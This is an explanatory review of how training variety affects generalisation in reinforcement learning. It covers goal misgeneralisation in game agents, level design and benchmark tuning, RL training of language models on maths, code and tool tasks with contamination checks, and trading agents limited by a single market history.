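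They tried this on artificial paths in a 20-by-20 grid. A path that led efficiently to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of coming from a goal-directed agent, compared with 7% for a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so in CoinRun they relied on watching the agents.

### How much variety fixes it?

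The agents improved greatly when just 2% of the training levels (2,000 of 100,000) had a randomly placed coin, and more such levels helped further. Another replication, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varied the area in which the coin could appear. When it could appear anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a training level, agents learned to collect coins anywhere in the level.

Other games needed more variation in training. Agents trained in a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner later went to that corner and ignored cheese elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner during training. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was often not in the corner itself.

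An agent can learn a substitute goal that only partly matches the real one. In another game, agents earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, agents went out of their way to collect keys they had no use for. Some spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys that showed what they were already carrying.

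### Choosing levels that expose the wrong goal

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why ordinary training can produce an agent that pursues a substitute for the intended goal. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the two goals call for different behaviour in a share $\alpha$ of training levels. An agent that pursues the substitute perfectly loses nothing in the other levels, so its average return is at most $\alpha$ below the best possible. If $\alpha$ is 1% and training ends within 2% of the best return, the training score does not rule this agent out. It could still fail every time in a test made up entirely of levels where the goals call for different behaviour.

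Their alternative is to train against the worst case:

$$\min_\pi \max_\Lambda G(\pi;\Lambda),$$

where $G$ is the average regret of policy $\pi$ (its shortfall from the best possible return) over a distribution of levels $\Lambda$. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese has moved, so a program that looks for high regret will keep selecting those levels. If the agent can see the whole level and training gets within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, the researchers prove that the agent falls at most $\varepsilon$ short on any distribution of levels.

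The experiments tested this in three grid games, with $\alpha$ between 0.001% and 10%. Agents trained on random levels learned the wrong goal until $\alpha$ reached about 10% in two of the games and 1% in the third. Choosing levels by regret usually worked at lower $\alpha$. In the game with cheese in the corner, every regret-based method succeeded at 1%. The best method, which also edits levels to create similar ones, succeeded in all three games at every positive $\alpha$ tested.

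That result depended on a solver that calculated the best possible return for each level. Without the solver, the program estimated this from the best return the agent had achieved on that level. In the keys-and-chests game, the estimate was so unreliable that the editing method did worse than ordinary training. If no training level separates the goals, choosing among existing levels can't help, although edits that create one can. The method also needs a reward that is correct in the rare levels that separate the goals.

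### Which goal will an agent pick up?

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict the substitute goal an agent would learn, rather than prevent it. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape, in a new maze every episode. Most of the agents then trained on a second object. They tested each agent with 276 pairs of objects, many of them unfamiliar, and recorded which object in each pair it reached first.

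The researchers fitted a single score to each object, and these scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs left out of the fitting. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Preferences from the first stage persisted through the second, even for features that no longer earned any reward, which suggests that later training on a corrected goal may not fully erase an earlier goal.

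However, agents do not always follow shape over colour. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. A designer therefore can't rely on a general rule about which feature an agent will follow.

The way an agent sees its surroundings matters too. Charniak (2020), in *Extrapolation in Gridworld Markov-Decision Processes*, trained agents in an empty 7-by-7 room and always tested them with the reward in a place it had never been in training. These are the shares of test games that the agents completed:

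| Agent | 1 training level | 4 training levels | 16 training levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-learning, always taking the best-rated move | 7% | 9% | 5% |
| REINFORCE, which samples its moves | 18% | 26% | 28% |
| REINFORCE, with the agent at the centre of its view | 35% | 88% | 90% |
| The same, with rotations and reflections built in | 89% | 97% | 100% |

The first agent tended to head for an old reward position or get stuck in a loop. An agent with a fixed view can apply little of what it learns about one square to another, whereas in a view centred on the agent, a reward up and to the left looks much the same from anywhere in the room. With built-in symmetry, one training level was about as useful as sixteen had been without it, though few real tasks are as symmetrical as an empty square room.

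### From generated levels to hand-designed ones

Moving the coin changes one thing about a level. A broader test is to train agents on generated levels and then try them on levels that people designed. Justesen and colleagues did this in 2018 in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*. They wrote a generator for each of four games, with a difficulty setting from 0 to 1, and gave agents a new level in every episode. Some agents trained only at the highest difficulty. For others, the difficulty started at 0, rose by 0.01 after each win and fell by 0.01 after each loss.

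For each game, the table takes the agent that did best on hard generated levels and gives its average score as a share of the maximum:

| Game | Training | Hard generated levels | Five hand-designed levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solarfox | Highest difficulty | 63% | 62% |
| Zelda | Adaptive difficulty | 66% | 29% |
| Boulderdash | Highest difficulty | 28% | 14% |
| Frogs | Adaptive difficulty | 57% | 0% |

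A test on generated levels alone would have ranked the Zelda and Solarfox agents about equal and missed the complete failure in Frogs. The Solarfox figure comes from a single training run, so it is less certain than the others.

To find out why the results differed, the researchers generated 1,000 hard levels per game and plotted them with the hand-designed ones on a map that placed similar levels close together. In Boulderdash, the hand-designed levels lay far from all the generated ones, probably because the generator made irregular caves while the human designers left a fixed amount of open space. In Frogs, one hand-designed level had a river on the starting row, which the generator never produced. The other four lay near a group of generated levels, and the researchers could not fully explain why agents failed there. The Zelda levels all fell into one group, yet scores still dropped by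 more than half, so similarity on the map is evidently not enough for agents to generalise.

Frogs may have had its own version of the coin problem. The goal is always at the top of the screen, and Justesen and colleagues suspect that this made navigation easy to learn. In Zelda, agents became good at killing enemies but only sometimes took the key and left through the door. The researchers could not tell whether the mazes were too hard or the agents had never learned to value the key.

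How the researchers used the generator also mattered. In Zelda, agents that trained with adaptive difficulty averaged 2.4 points on the hand-designed levels, compared with 1.4 for those that trained only on hard levels. In Frogs, agents that trained only on hard levels never learned to play. Agents that trained on four of the hand-designed Zelda levels scored 1.9 on the fifth, while no agent that trained on generated levels reached 1 there, even with an endless supply. One test level is weak evidence, but like the other results, it suggests that the number of levels matters less if they are the wrong kind.

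### The argument against seeds alone

None of these failures would show up in a benchmark where researchers can set only the seed. This is the core of Kirk and colleagues' objection to purely generated benchmarks. A seed changes the layout, colours and enemies together, so researchers can't tell from a low score which of them caused the failure. To find out, they would have to label the generated levels or take the generator apart, and even then they might be unable to set each feature to a chosen value. Langosco and colleagues had to modify CoinRun because no seed would move the coin.

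Kirk and colleagues argue that no method can improve generalisation to every kind of variation, because a change that helps with one kind may hurt with another. A single score over levels that mix several kinds of variation doesn't show this trade-off.

Some environments already offer the mix of generated and controllable features that Kirk and colleagues favour. Obstacle Tower generates its floor plans but lets researchers choose the visual style, and MiniHack lets them specify as much of a level as they like and fills in the rest. *C-Procgen* (Tan, Wang and Wang, 2023) has since added this kind of control to Procgen, with access to more than 200 game contexts across its sixteen games.

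### The case for generated benchmarks

Kirk and colleagues would keep procedural generation, noting that it is often the only good way to get a wide variety of layouts. Of the 55 environments they surveyed, 21 use seed-based generation. Random generation also produces combinations that nobody planned, whereas a set of controls covers only the differences its designer thought of.

Generated levels also made the coin experiment informative. Langosco and colleagues point out that agents without varied training tend to memorise sequences of moves, and such an agent would have failed when the coin was moved. Researchers can see that an agent is heading for the wrong place only if it can handle unfamiliar levels.

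*Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), which describes a Procgen competition, adds the practical argument that the games require little enough computation for individuals with limited computing power to reproduce results.

Human-designed games can also contain regularities that agents come to rely on. *JAXtari* (2026) argues that Atari games are free of the "experimenter bias" of environments that researchers build for themselves, because professionals made them for players. But in Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball by a fixed rule. Blüml and colleagues describe how agents learned to judge the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, and did worse when researchers hid the opponent or changed its behaviour. Maps of which parts of the image influenced the agent had not revealed this problem, because they highlighted the ball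 as well as both paddles.

A policy that people can read may give earlier warning that an agent has not learned the intended task. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) used a small decision tree as the policy in a task where the goal was always in the top right corner. The tree showed that the agent had not learned to look for the goal.

### Years of tuning on the same games

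A benchmark can also mislead a whole field if researchers keep adjusting their algorithms to the same sixteen games, even when fresh seeds stop agents from memorising levels. Taboga and colleagues give this as a reason for building a benchmark from heating systems instead of more games.

Most of the evidence comes from Atari. In *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Castro (2025) compared DQN with Rainbow, an algorithm that adds several improvements to it, and found that their ranking could change dramatically with the choice of games. Castro also recalls that the developers of a method called SimPLe reported that it beat Rainbow when both had only 100,000 timesteps. Another group then tuned Rainbow for this short training period, and it beat SimPLe by a wide margin. *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*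 (2024) suggests that both versions of Rainbow may be over-tuned, the original to long training and the newer one to short training.

These cases show that rankings depend on the games and the tuning, but they don't quite show that years of progress fail to carry over. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes a stricter rule that an algorithm must use the same hyperparameters in every environment. That would prevent tuning to each game separately, but an algorithm could still be tuned to the collection as a whole.

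For Procgen, the evidence is thinner and mixed. Cobbe and colleagues tuned PPO on Procgen, then ran the same version on Atari and got competitive results. But that was in 2019, before other researchers had spent years on the benchmark. Some later methods build in facts about the games. For example, Kirk and colleagues describe IDAAC, which discourages the network from encoding how much of the episode has passed. This helps in Procgen, where the best move never depends on the time, but it could hurt performance in a task with a deadline. A direct test would rank today's Procgen methods on sixteen new games that nobody has tuned for.

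## How does the number of training tasks affect language models trained by reinforcement learning?

Researchers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. These models first learn from very large amounts of text, in a stage called pretraining, so they don't start reinforcement learning with random moves as most game agents do. Pretraining changes how many training tasks they need and makes it harder to tell whether a test task is new to them.

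### What takes the place of a level

In the usual set-up, the model receives a prompt, such as a maths problem, and writes an answer. A program checks the answer and typically gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Most of the experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm related to PPO, or a variant of it. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and GRPO compares the reward $r_i$ of each answer with the rewards of the whole group:

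$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more probable and those with a negative $A_i$ less probable. If two answers out of eight are correct, each correct one has an $A_i$ of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from them. A problem the model never solves is therefore like the hard Procgen levels on which PPO never found a reward.

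A prompt is the closest equivalent of a level, but some studies count larger units, such as a type of problem or a simulated online service with its own tools and database. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, distinguish three ways to add training data. Their distinction can be applied to a hotel-booking assistant and to CoinRun:

| What is added | What changes | Hotel booking | CoinRun |
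|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectories | Only the number or quality of attempts | Another attempt at the same booking | Another episode on the same level |
| Tasks | Goals, constraints or starting conditions | A booking with other dates and a lower budget | A new level |
| Environments | The available actions, their effects, what the agent observes, or the feedback | A booking system with different tools and rules | A different game |

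New code doesn't always make a new environment. To compare environments $E$ and $E'$, Zhang and colleagues define

$$d(E, E') = \sup_{\pi \in \Pi} D\big(P(z_{1:H} \mid \pi, E),\; P(z_{1:H} \mid \pi, E')\big),$$

where $z_{1:H}$ is the record of observations, actions and feedback over $H$ steps, $\Pi$ is a set of policies used as probes, and $D$ measures the difference between two probability distributions. If $d$ is zero, none of the probes can tell the two environments apart, however different their code.

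Zhang and colleagues argue that agents must train in many environments to cope with unfamiliar rules, and that more attempts or tasks under the same rules are not a substitute. Their paper is a position paper, so the evidence has to come from experiments. The experiments described here used open models with at most 72 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and larger models may behave differently.

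### One problem instead of 1,209

The most surprising result is from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, on sets of different sizes. MATH500 is a test of 500 maths problems, and the last column averages it with five other maths benchmarks:

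| Training problems | MATH500 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| 1 | 73.6% | 35.7% |
| 2 | 74.8% | 36.6% |
| 1,209 | 73.6% | 35.9% |

One of the problems that worked well asks for the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. The model could already do nearly all of it and had trouble only with the last step, finding the cube root of 2,048. The answer in the data set, 12.8, was slightly wrong, as the cube root is about 12.7.

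Training accuracy on this problem levelled off within 100 steps, but the benchmark average rose another 3.4 points by step 1,540. Each step included 1,024 attempts at the problem. After about 1.4 million attempts, the model began to mix its solution with meaningless text in several languages but still answered test problems normally. By contrast, the maze agents that replayed the same ten levels failed on new ones.

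Wang and colleagues found that a large part of the improvement, both with some single problems and with the full set, came from learning to present an answer properly, which had little to do with the content of the problem. Before training, the model responded to one test question by repeating it and then writing "Highlight" over and over, without a final answer. When the researchers removed the reward and only encouraged the model to vary its output, its MATH500 score still rose to 63.4%, compared with a best score of about 75% with the sail problem and its reward.

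The researchers also picked the best saved version of each model by its benchmark scores, which biases all the trained scores upwards. They found their best problems by first training on all 1,209, but this matters less because nearly every problem they tried raised the MATH500 score by about 30 points or more. The main exceptions were a problem with a wrong answer in the data and one that was too hard.

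### Where one problem is not enough

Four months later, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, repeated the experiment with two other models and added logic puzzles. They predicted that a single problem would be enough only if the model was already good at the task. To measure this, they used pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is correct. If $c$ of $n$ sampled answers to a problem are correct, the estimate is

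$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

A model that solves a problem in 4 of 16 attempts has a pass@1 of 25% but a pass@8 of 96% on that problem. It can usually find the solution within eight attempts, so training only has to make it do so more reliably.

These are some of the results. SynLogic is a collection of 35 types of generated puzzle, and Operation is one category of another puzzle benchmark:

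| Model and test | Before training | One selected problem | Full training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 40.8 | 65.2 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 27.2 | 69.2 | 82.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5 | 0.8 | 42.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 32.5 | 30.3 | 38.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Operation | 60.4 | 69.2 | 76.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SynLogic | 0.8 | 0.8 | 21.0 |

The full set did best in every row, and on SynLogic it was the only one that helped. However, the selected logic puzzle was a poor test because the models never solved it at the start, so they had nothing to learn from. The researchers therefore also tried two easier puzzles. Both models soon learned to solve them and improved on other puzzles of the same type, but not on puzzles of other types.

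This resembles the game results more closely. Training on one puzzle can improve a skill the model partly has, but to learn many types of puzzle, it has to train on many types. This is also consistent with the robot-arm experiment by Choi and colleagues, where a model that already had some skill needed only a few dozen training scenes.

### Repeating a limited set of problems

Between one problem and thousands, the practical question is how often a model can usefully repeat the same ones. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, fixed the total amount of training and varied the number of different problems:

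$$D_{\text{unique}} \times \tau = D_{\text{total}},$$

where $\tau$ is the number of times the model sees each problem. With a total of 50,000, for example, $\tau = 25$ means 2,000 different problems and $\tau = 100$ means 500. Each set had a similar mix of difficulties, and the model always went from easy problems to hard ones.

Repeating the training problems up to 25 times did not significantly increase the final error rate on new maths problems, but with 100 repetitions the model clearly overfitted. Tan and colleagues conclude that the total amount of training matters more than the number of different problems.

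In the CoinRun experiment, which had the same design, cutting the number of training levels from 16,000 to 500 lowered test scores sharply, but cutting it from about 2 million to 16,000 made almost no difference. A 25-fold reduction can therefore be harmless if the original set is large enough, and the original set of maths problems may have been that large.

It is less clear why 100 repetitions caused overfitting in Tan and colleagues' experiments when Wang and colleagues could repeat one problem many more times. Wang and colleagues' model already specialised in mathematics, and they reported its best saved version, whereas Tan and colleagues compared scores at the end of training. Wang and colleagues also rewarded varied output, which they found helped the model keep improving after it had mastered the problem.

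### Generated reasoning problems

Collecting problems with reliable answers is expensive, so researchers have turned to generators like those used for games. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) describes a library of more than 100 generators for algebra, logic, graph problems, puzzles and other tasks. Each generator has settings for difficulty, structure and wording. For example, a task that involves spelling words backwards can be made harder by using longer words. One model started this task with three-letter words and moved to longer ones as it improved. It learned faster and ended with a higher score than a model that trained on all lengths from the start.

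In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built 400 such generators, which they call environments. Each one produces a single type of problem, such as sorting a list or solving a Sudoku, so an environment corresponds to a whole game like CoinRun and its problems to levels. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, many of these environments might count only as new tasks, because the model always just writes an answer and receives a score. A program that checks answers is often easier to write than one that solves the problems. For an integration problem, for instance, the program can start with the answer and differentiate it to create the question.

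RLVE adjusts the difficulty of each environment separately:

1. Training starts with problems at the lowest difficulty.
2. When the model gets at least 90% of answers right at the highest difficulty reached so far, the program adds the next one.
3. Once the range of difficulties reaches a set width, the program drops the easiest one each time it adds a harder one.

Like prioritised level replay in Procgen, this keeps the model training on problems it can still learn from. With a fixed range of difficulties, the model either ran out of useful problems or spent much of its training on unsuitable ones.

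To test the effect of variety, Zeng and colleagues held out 50 randomly chosen environments and wrote a test of 50 problems from each. They trained models on up to 256 of the others. Scores on the held-out environments consistently improved as models trained on more environments. This result is the closest parallel to the game curves.

They also trained on all 400 environments, starting from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving on its original data. The model's average score on six outside benchmarks rose by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing with the original data raised it by 0.49 points, with more than three times as much computation. The new problems therefore helped, but the difficulty adjustment was also new, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from having 400 types of problem.

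*TRON* (2026) extends the approach to problems with images and has 520 environments.

### One kind of coding problem or four

Adding more problems of the same kind may improve a language model only a little. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on either 25,000 or 81,000 real programming problems. Improvement levelled off early in both cases, and the larger set did not bring a proportionally larger gain.

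They then generated problems with a "teacher" model. The teacher received a piece of existing code as inspiration and wrote a problem, and a "student" model tried to solve it 32 times. The teacher used the results to write an easier or harder version, and repeated this over six rounds. The problems came from four environments:

| Environment | What the model receives | What it has to find |
|---|---|---|
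| Induction | A description and examples of inputs and outputs | A program that fits them |
| Abduction | A program and its output | An input that gives this output |
| Deduction | A program and an input | The output |
| Fuzzing | A program and a test of it | A valid input that makes the test fail |

One group of models trained on 20,000 induction problems and another on 5,000 problems from each of the four environments. The second group did clearly better on maths benchmarks, although neither had trained on maths. On new programming problems, it was slightly less likely to succeed with one attempt, but more likely to succeed at least once in ten attempts. The first group improved on easy programming problems but got worse on medium ones, a trade-off the second group avoided.

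The results were similar when the researchers compared the four environments with 25,000 real problems. Llama-3.1-8B, too, scored higher in maths and had a higher success rate in ten attempts with the 20,000 generated problems. The comparison between one environment and four is cleaner, because real and generated problems also differ in difficulty and style.

Easy problems were less useful for training language models than easy levels seem to be for training agents in games. Sancaktar and colleagues trained models on 3,036 easy, medium or hard problems, which the student model had solved in roughly 80–90%, 40–60% and 5–15% of attempts, respectively. Easy problems gave the fastest early gains, but medium ones led to equal or better results overall and better results on harder test problems. A pretrained model can already earn some rewards on medium problems, so it needs easy ones less to get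 started.

### From 50 to 85 tool environments

*ENVFACTORY* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that automatically writes environments where an assistant can practise tasks that take many steps of tool use, such as booking hotels or managing files. AI agents look up real online services, write a database and working tools that imitate them, and test the result. The system produced 85 environments with 842 tools, in areas such as travel, finance and office work.

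Xu and colleagues first trained the models to imitate 1,622 example conversations, then trained them with reinforcement learning on 953 others. They repeated this with random subsets of 50 and 75 of the 85 environments. At all three model sizes, scores on a separate test of multi-step tool use rose with the number of environments. Scores rose more from 50 to 75 environments than from 75 to 85, which the researchers interpret as diminishing returns.

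That interpretation is weak, since the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the environments also supplied the example conversations, so fewer environments may have meant fewer conversations.

The number of environments does not explain the differences between systems either. These are average scores across four tool-use benchmarks for models based on Qwen3-4B:

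| Training data | Environments | Training tasks | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 24.1 |
| AWM | 526 | 3,315 | 25.5 |
| EnvScaler | 191 | 11,572 | 29.6 |
| EnvFactory, imitation only | 85 | 1,622 | 27.3 |
| EnvFactory, imitation and reinforcement learning | 85 | 2,575 | 30.8 |

The system trained on the most environments improved the least. The number of environments, like the number of generated game levels, is a poor measure of how much they differ from each other or how closely they resemble the test.

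### Test problems the model may already have seen

A language model's pretraining data may include its test problems and their solutions, whereas a Procgen agent can't have encountered its test levels before training starts. Excluding those problems from the reinforcement-learning data doesn't undo the earlier exposure, and outsiders usually can't search the pretraining data for them. The same problem arises when a model is tested on past markets if its pretraining data covers them.

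Wu and colleagues checked for this by giving models the first part of a test question and asking them to continue. Given the first 60% of each MATH500 question, Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 21.2% of cases, and Llama-3.1-8B in 3.8%. On AMC 2023, another maths test, the figures were 33.7% and 0%.

When the researchers gave rewards at random, Qwen's MATH500 score still rose from 40.8 to 57.5, while Llama's fell from 32.5 to 26.8. Memorisation was a plausible explanation for this difference. But random rewards also raised both models' scores on the Operation puzzles, where neither model could complete any of the questions. Wu and colleagues conclude that existing skill, not memorised test questions, explains why such weak training can work.

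The check can't rule out memorisation entirely. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) points out that this kind of test can miss problems the model has read in different words. The paper recommends using fresh test sets too, and treating reported gains in reasoning as provisional unless they come with a check for contamination.

Reinforcement learning can also make it harder to detect that a model was trained on test problems. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers deliberately trained a model on test problems and then used a detector to tell these from other problems. The detector scored 91.5% on a scale where 50% is guessing. After 280 steps of reinforcement learning, the detector's score was close to 50%, while the model's test scores had gone up. *LaRA* (2026) looked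 at activity inside the network instead and found that the difference between leaked and clean problems grew during reinforcement learning. The leaked problems in that study were in the reinforcement-learning data itself, so its method might not detect leaks from earlier training.

### Held-out tasks that resemble the training tasks

Newly generated problems avoid part of this difficulty, because the model can't have already read a list of numbers that was just generated at random, though it will have read a great deal about sorting lists. A new problem may also differ from the training problems only in its numbers, just as two small mazes may have the same layout.

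Holding out whole types of problem is stricter, but the types can still overlap. Zeng and colleagues picked their 50 held-out environments, which they call out-of-distribution, at random from a collection that one team had built by the same principles. A held-out graph puzzle may therefore closely resemble one in the training set. This is much like testing a game agent on levels generated from new seeds. The number of environments also limits the test's precision. By Hoeffding's inequality, 50 independent environments give a margin of up to ±19 percentage points on the average success rate over all such environments, even with 2,500 problems.

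Stojanovski and colleagues went further and tested models on categories that they had left out of training altogether. They used Qwen2.5-3B:

| Trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Algebra | 23.8% | 52.9% |
| Algorithms | Geometry | 0.8% | 23.2% |
| Games | Algebra | 23.8% | 45.6% |
| Logic | Graphs | 19.8% | 28.9% |
| Logic | Games | 8.4% | 7.6% |
| Algebra | ARC (pattern puzzles) | 6.5% | 4.2% |

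The largest gains are hard to interpret because training also rewarded the model for formatting its answers correctly. A model that solves under 1% of geometry problems may be failing partly because the checker can't parse its answers. If so, some of its measured gain in geometry would come from better formatting, as did part of the gain in the single-problem results.

Other results suggest that transfer is limited. When Tan and colleagues trained models on mathematics, scores rose on other maths tests but barely changed in programming and science, and some of the larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

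## Why is one market's history a small training set?

A trading agent usually learns from market history, the one recorded sequence of prices and orders, because nobody can rerun the last ten years of a stock market. That record can hold millions of numbers and still contain few different situations. In CoinRun, by contrast, the generator can build more levels from new seeds.

### Training by replay

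Théate and Ernst (2020), in *An Application of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Algorithmic Trading*, trained a version of DQN to trade one stock. Each day the agent sees recent prices and trading volumes. It then either holds as many shares as it can afford or sells borrowed shares, which pays off if the price falls. The program moves on to the next recorded day and updates the agent's cash $x_t$ and number of shares $n_t$:

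$$x_{t+1} = x_t - Q_t\,p_t - C\,|Q_t|\,p_t, \qquad n_{t+1} = n_t + Q_t.$$

$Q_t$ is the number of shares the agent buys (negative if it sells), $p_t$ is the recorded price, and $C$ is a trading cost of 0.1%. The reward is the daily percentage change in the total value of the agent's cash and shares. The next price, $p_{t+1}$, comes from the record whatever the agent does, which is a reasonable assumption if its orders are small compared with the rest of the market.

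Théate and Ernst write that they have a single real trajectory and generate all the others "from this unique true trajectory" by pairing the recorded prices with different trades. With two choices a day for about 1,500 training days, there are more than $10^{450}$ possible sequences of decisions, but they all use the same prices. They also carried out the opposite of each decision in a copy of the environment, which doubled the number of transitions but added no new prices.

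The whole record is therefore more like one level than many. An agent exploring a maze can reach a corridor it has never seen, but its actions in a replayed market change only what it owns.

The researchers trained a separate agent for each of 30 stocks and index funds on data from 2012 to 2017, then tested it on data from 2018 and 2019. They used several methods to reduce overfitting, including dropout and training on slightly altered copies of the data, but the Tesla agents still did much better in training than in testing. For Apple, the test score was sometimes higher than the training score because the test years were easier to trade. The gap between training and test scores therefore reflects both overfitting and changes in the market.

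The agents' average Sharpe ratio, which divides the average return by its standard deviation, was 0.404, compared with 0.369 for buying and holding each stock. For the three US index funds, the two ratios were identical to three decimal places. This fits Théate and Ernst's finding that agents often drifted towards holding when active trading looked too uncertain.

### Counting the episodes in ten years

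Ten years of daily prices is about 2,520 trading days. A researcher can cut them into episodes in several ways:

| Training episodes | Number of episodes | Different days |
|---|---|---|
| The whole record | 1 | 2,520 |
| Separate years | 10 | 2,520 |
| Separate years, each replayed 1,000 times | 10,000 | 2,520 |
| Every possible run of 252 days | 2,269 | 2,520 |

The last row comes from 2,520 − 252 + 1. Neighbouring episodes in that row share 251 of their 252 days, and most days appear in 252 different episodes. Varying the start helps a little, because the agent meets the same day with different holdings and a different amount of time left. But a crash in the seventh year gives the agent only one example of a crash, even if many episodes include it.

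Recording prices every minute adds timesteps but doesn't lengthen the period they cover. The extra timesteps help more with short tasks, because ten years contain far more separate half-hours than separate years. A longer record adds new market conditions, but the older data may describe a market that no longer exists.

Adding more assets also helps less than their number suggests, because interest rates, recessions and changes of mood move many prices at once. If $N$ return series have the same variance and every pair has correlation $\rho$, their average is only as precise as the average of

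$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent series. With a correlation of 0.3, 30 stocks are worth about 3.1 independent ones and 100 stocks about 3.3. No number of stocks can raise this above $1/\rho \approx 3.3$. Different companies do give an agent different patterns to learn from, but they all went through the same market-wide events.

### Overfitting in trade execution

The most direct evidence that too few market samples cause overfitting comes from trade execution, where an agent has to sell a given number of shares within a set time at the best possible price. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution*, divide what the agent observes into two parts. The context $c$ is everything about the market, such as recent prices and orders. The state $s$ is private to the agent and consists of the shares and time it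 has left. If $a$ is the agent's action, the two parts change separately:

$$P(c', s' \mid c, s, a) = P_c(c' \mid c)\,P_s(s' \mid c, s, a).$$

The action appears only in the second factor, so the agent can't influence the market. The context $c$ changes at every timestep, whereas the context of a generated level stays fixed for an episode. A simulator can apply the simple rules for $s$ as often as the researcher likes, but the only evidence about the complicated behaviour of $c$ is a fixed set of recordings.

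Zhang and colleagues prove that for some markets of this kind, any algorithm needs at least on the order of

$$\frac{|\mathcal{C}|\,\ln(|\mathcal{C}|/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}$$

context samples to estimate the value of every action to within $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$. Here $|\mathcal{C}|$ is the number of possible contexts and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The number of simulated trades doesn't appear in the formula, so more practice on the same recordings can't replace new ones.

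Often only a small part of the context matters for the decision. Suppose a known rule sorts the contexts into $|\mathcal{X}|$ groups that contain everything relevant. Then a number of samples on the order of

$$\frac{|\mathcal{X}|^2\,\ln(|\mathcal{X}|/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\varepsilon^2}$$

is enough. For example, 30 price moves that can each go up or down form about a billion contexts. If all that matters is which of ten trends and ten levels of volatility the market is in, there are 100 groups, and $|\mathcal{X}|^2$ is only 10,000. However, this result assumes that researchers know the rule and can collect samples from any group they choose, which a recorded market doesn't allow.

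### Learning a compact description of the market

Since the rule is unknown in practice, Zhang and colleagues trained a network to approximate it. In their first method, CASH, the network learns to use current market data to predict a few chosen statistics of what came next in the recording, such as the price trend, volatility and the gap between the best buying and selling prices. The researchers then freeze this network and train the policy on its predictions. In the second method, CATE, the system also learns which statistics to predict. Neither agent receives future data during the test.

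They first tried this on artificial prices with a random trend and random noise. The agent saw the last 30 price changes and decided how to spread a sale over the next 30 timesteps. The scores show how far it beat the average price:

| Price samples | Standard agent, training | Standard agent, test | CASH, training | CASH, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.86 | 1.83 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 10,000 | 2.54 | 1.60 | 1.83 | 1.81 |
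| 1,000 | 4.03 | 1.41 | 2.16 | 1.96 |

With fewer samples, the standard agent's training score more than doubled while its test score fell. It had memorised when each recorded price would peak and sold nearly everything at that moment. CASH largely prevented this. Compressing the market data into two numbers, without training them to predict anything, left the agent with a score near zero at both larger sample sizes.

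The main experiment used 100 heavily traded Chinese stocks. Agents trained on data from April to June 2022 and had 30 minutes to sell shares equal to 0.5% of the previous day's trading volume. The researchers tuned them on July and tested them on August. Costs are in basis points (hundredths of a percent) below the average market price, so a negative cost means that the agent sold above it:

| Agent | Training cost | Test cost | Gap |
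|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sales at regular intervals | – | 14.1 | – |
| PPO with a teacher that knows future prices | −4.9 | 11.9 | 16.8 |
| Tuned DQN | 2.0 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| Tuned DQN with CASH | 2.2 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| Tuned DQN with CATE | −2.9 | 0.0 | 2.9 |
| Tuned PPO | −1.0 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| Tuned PPO with CASH | −4.7 | −4.6 | 0.1 |
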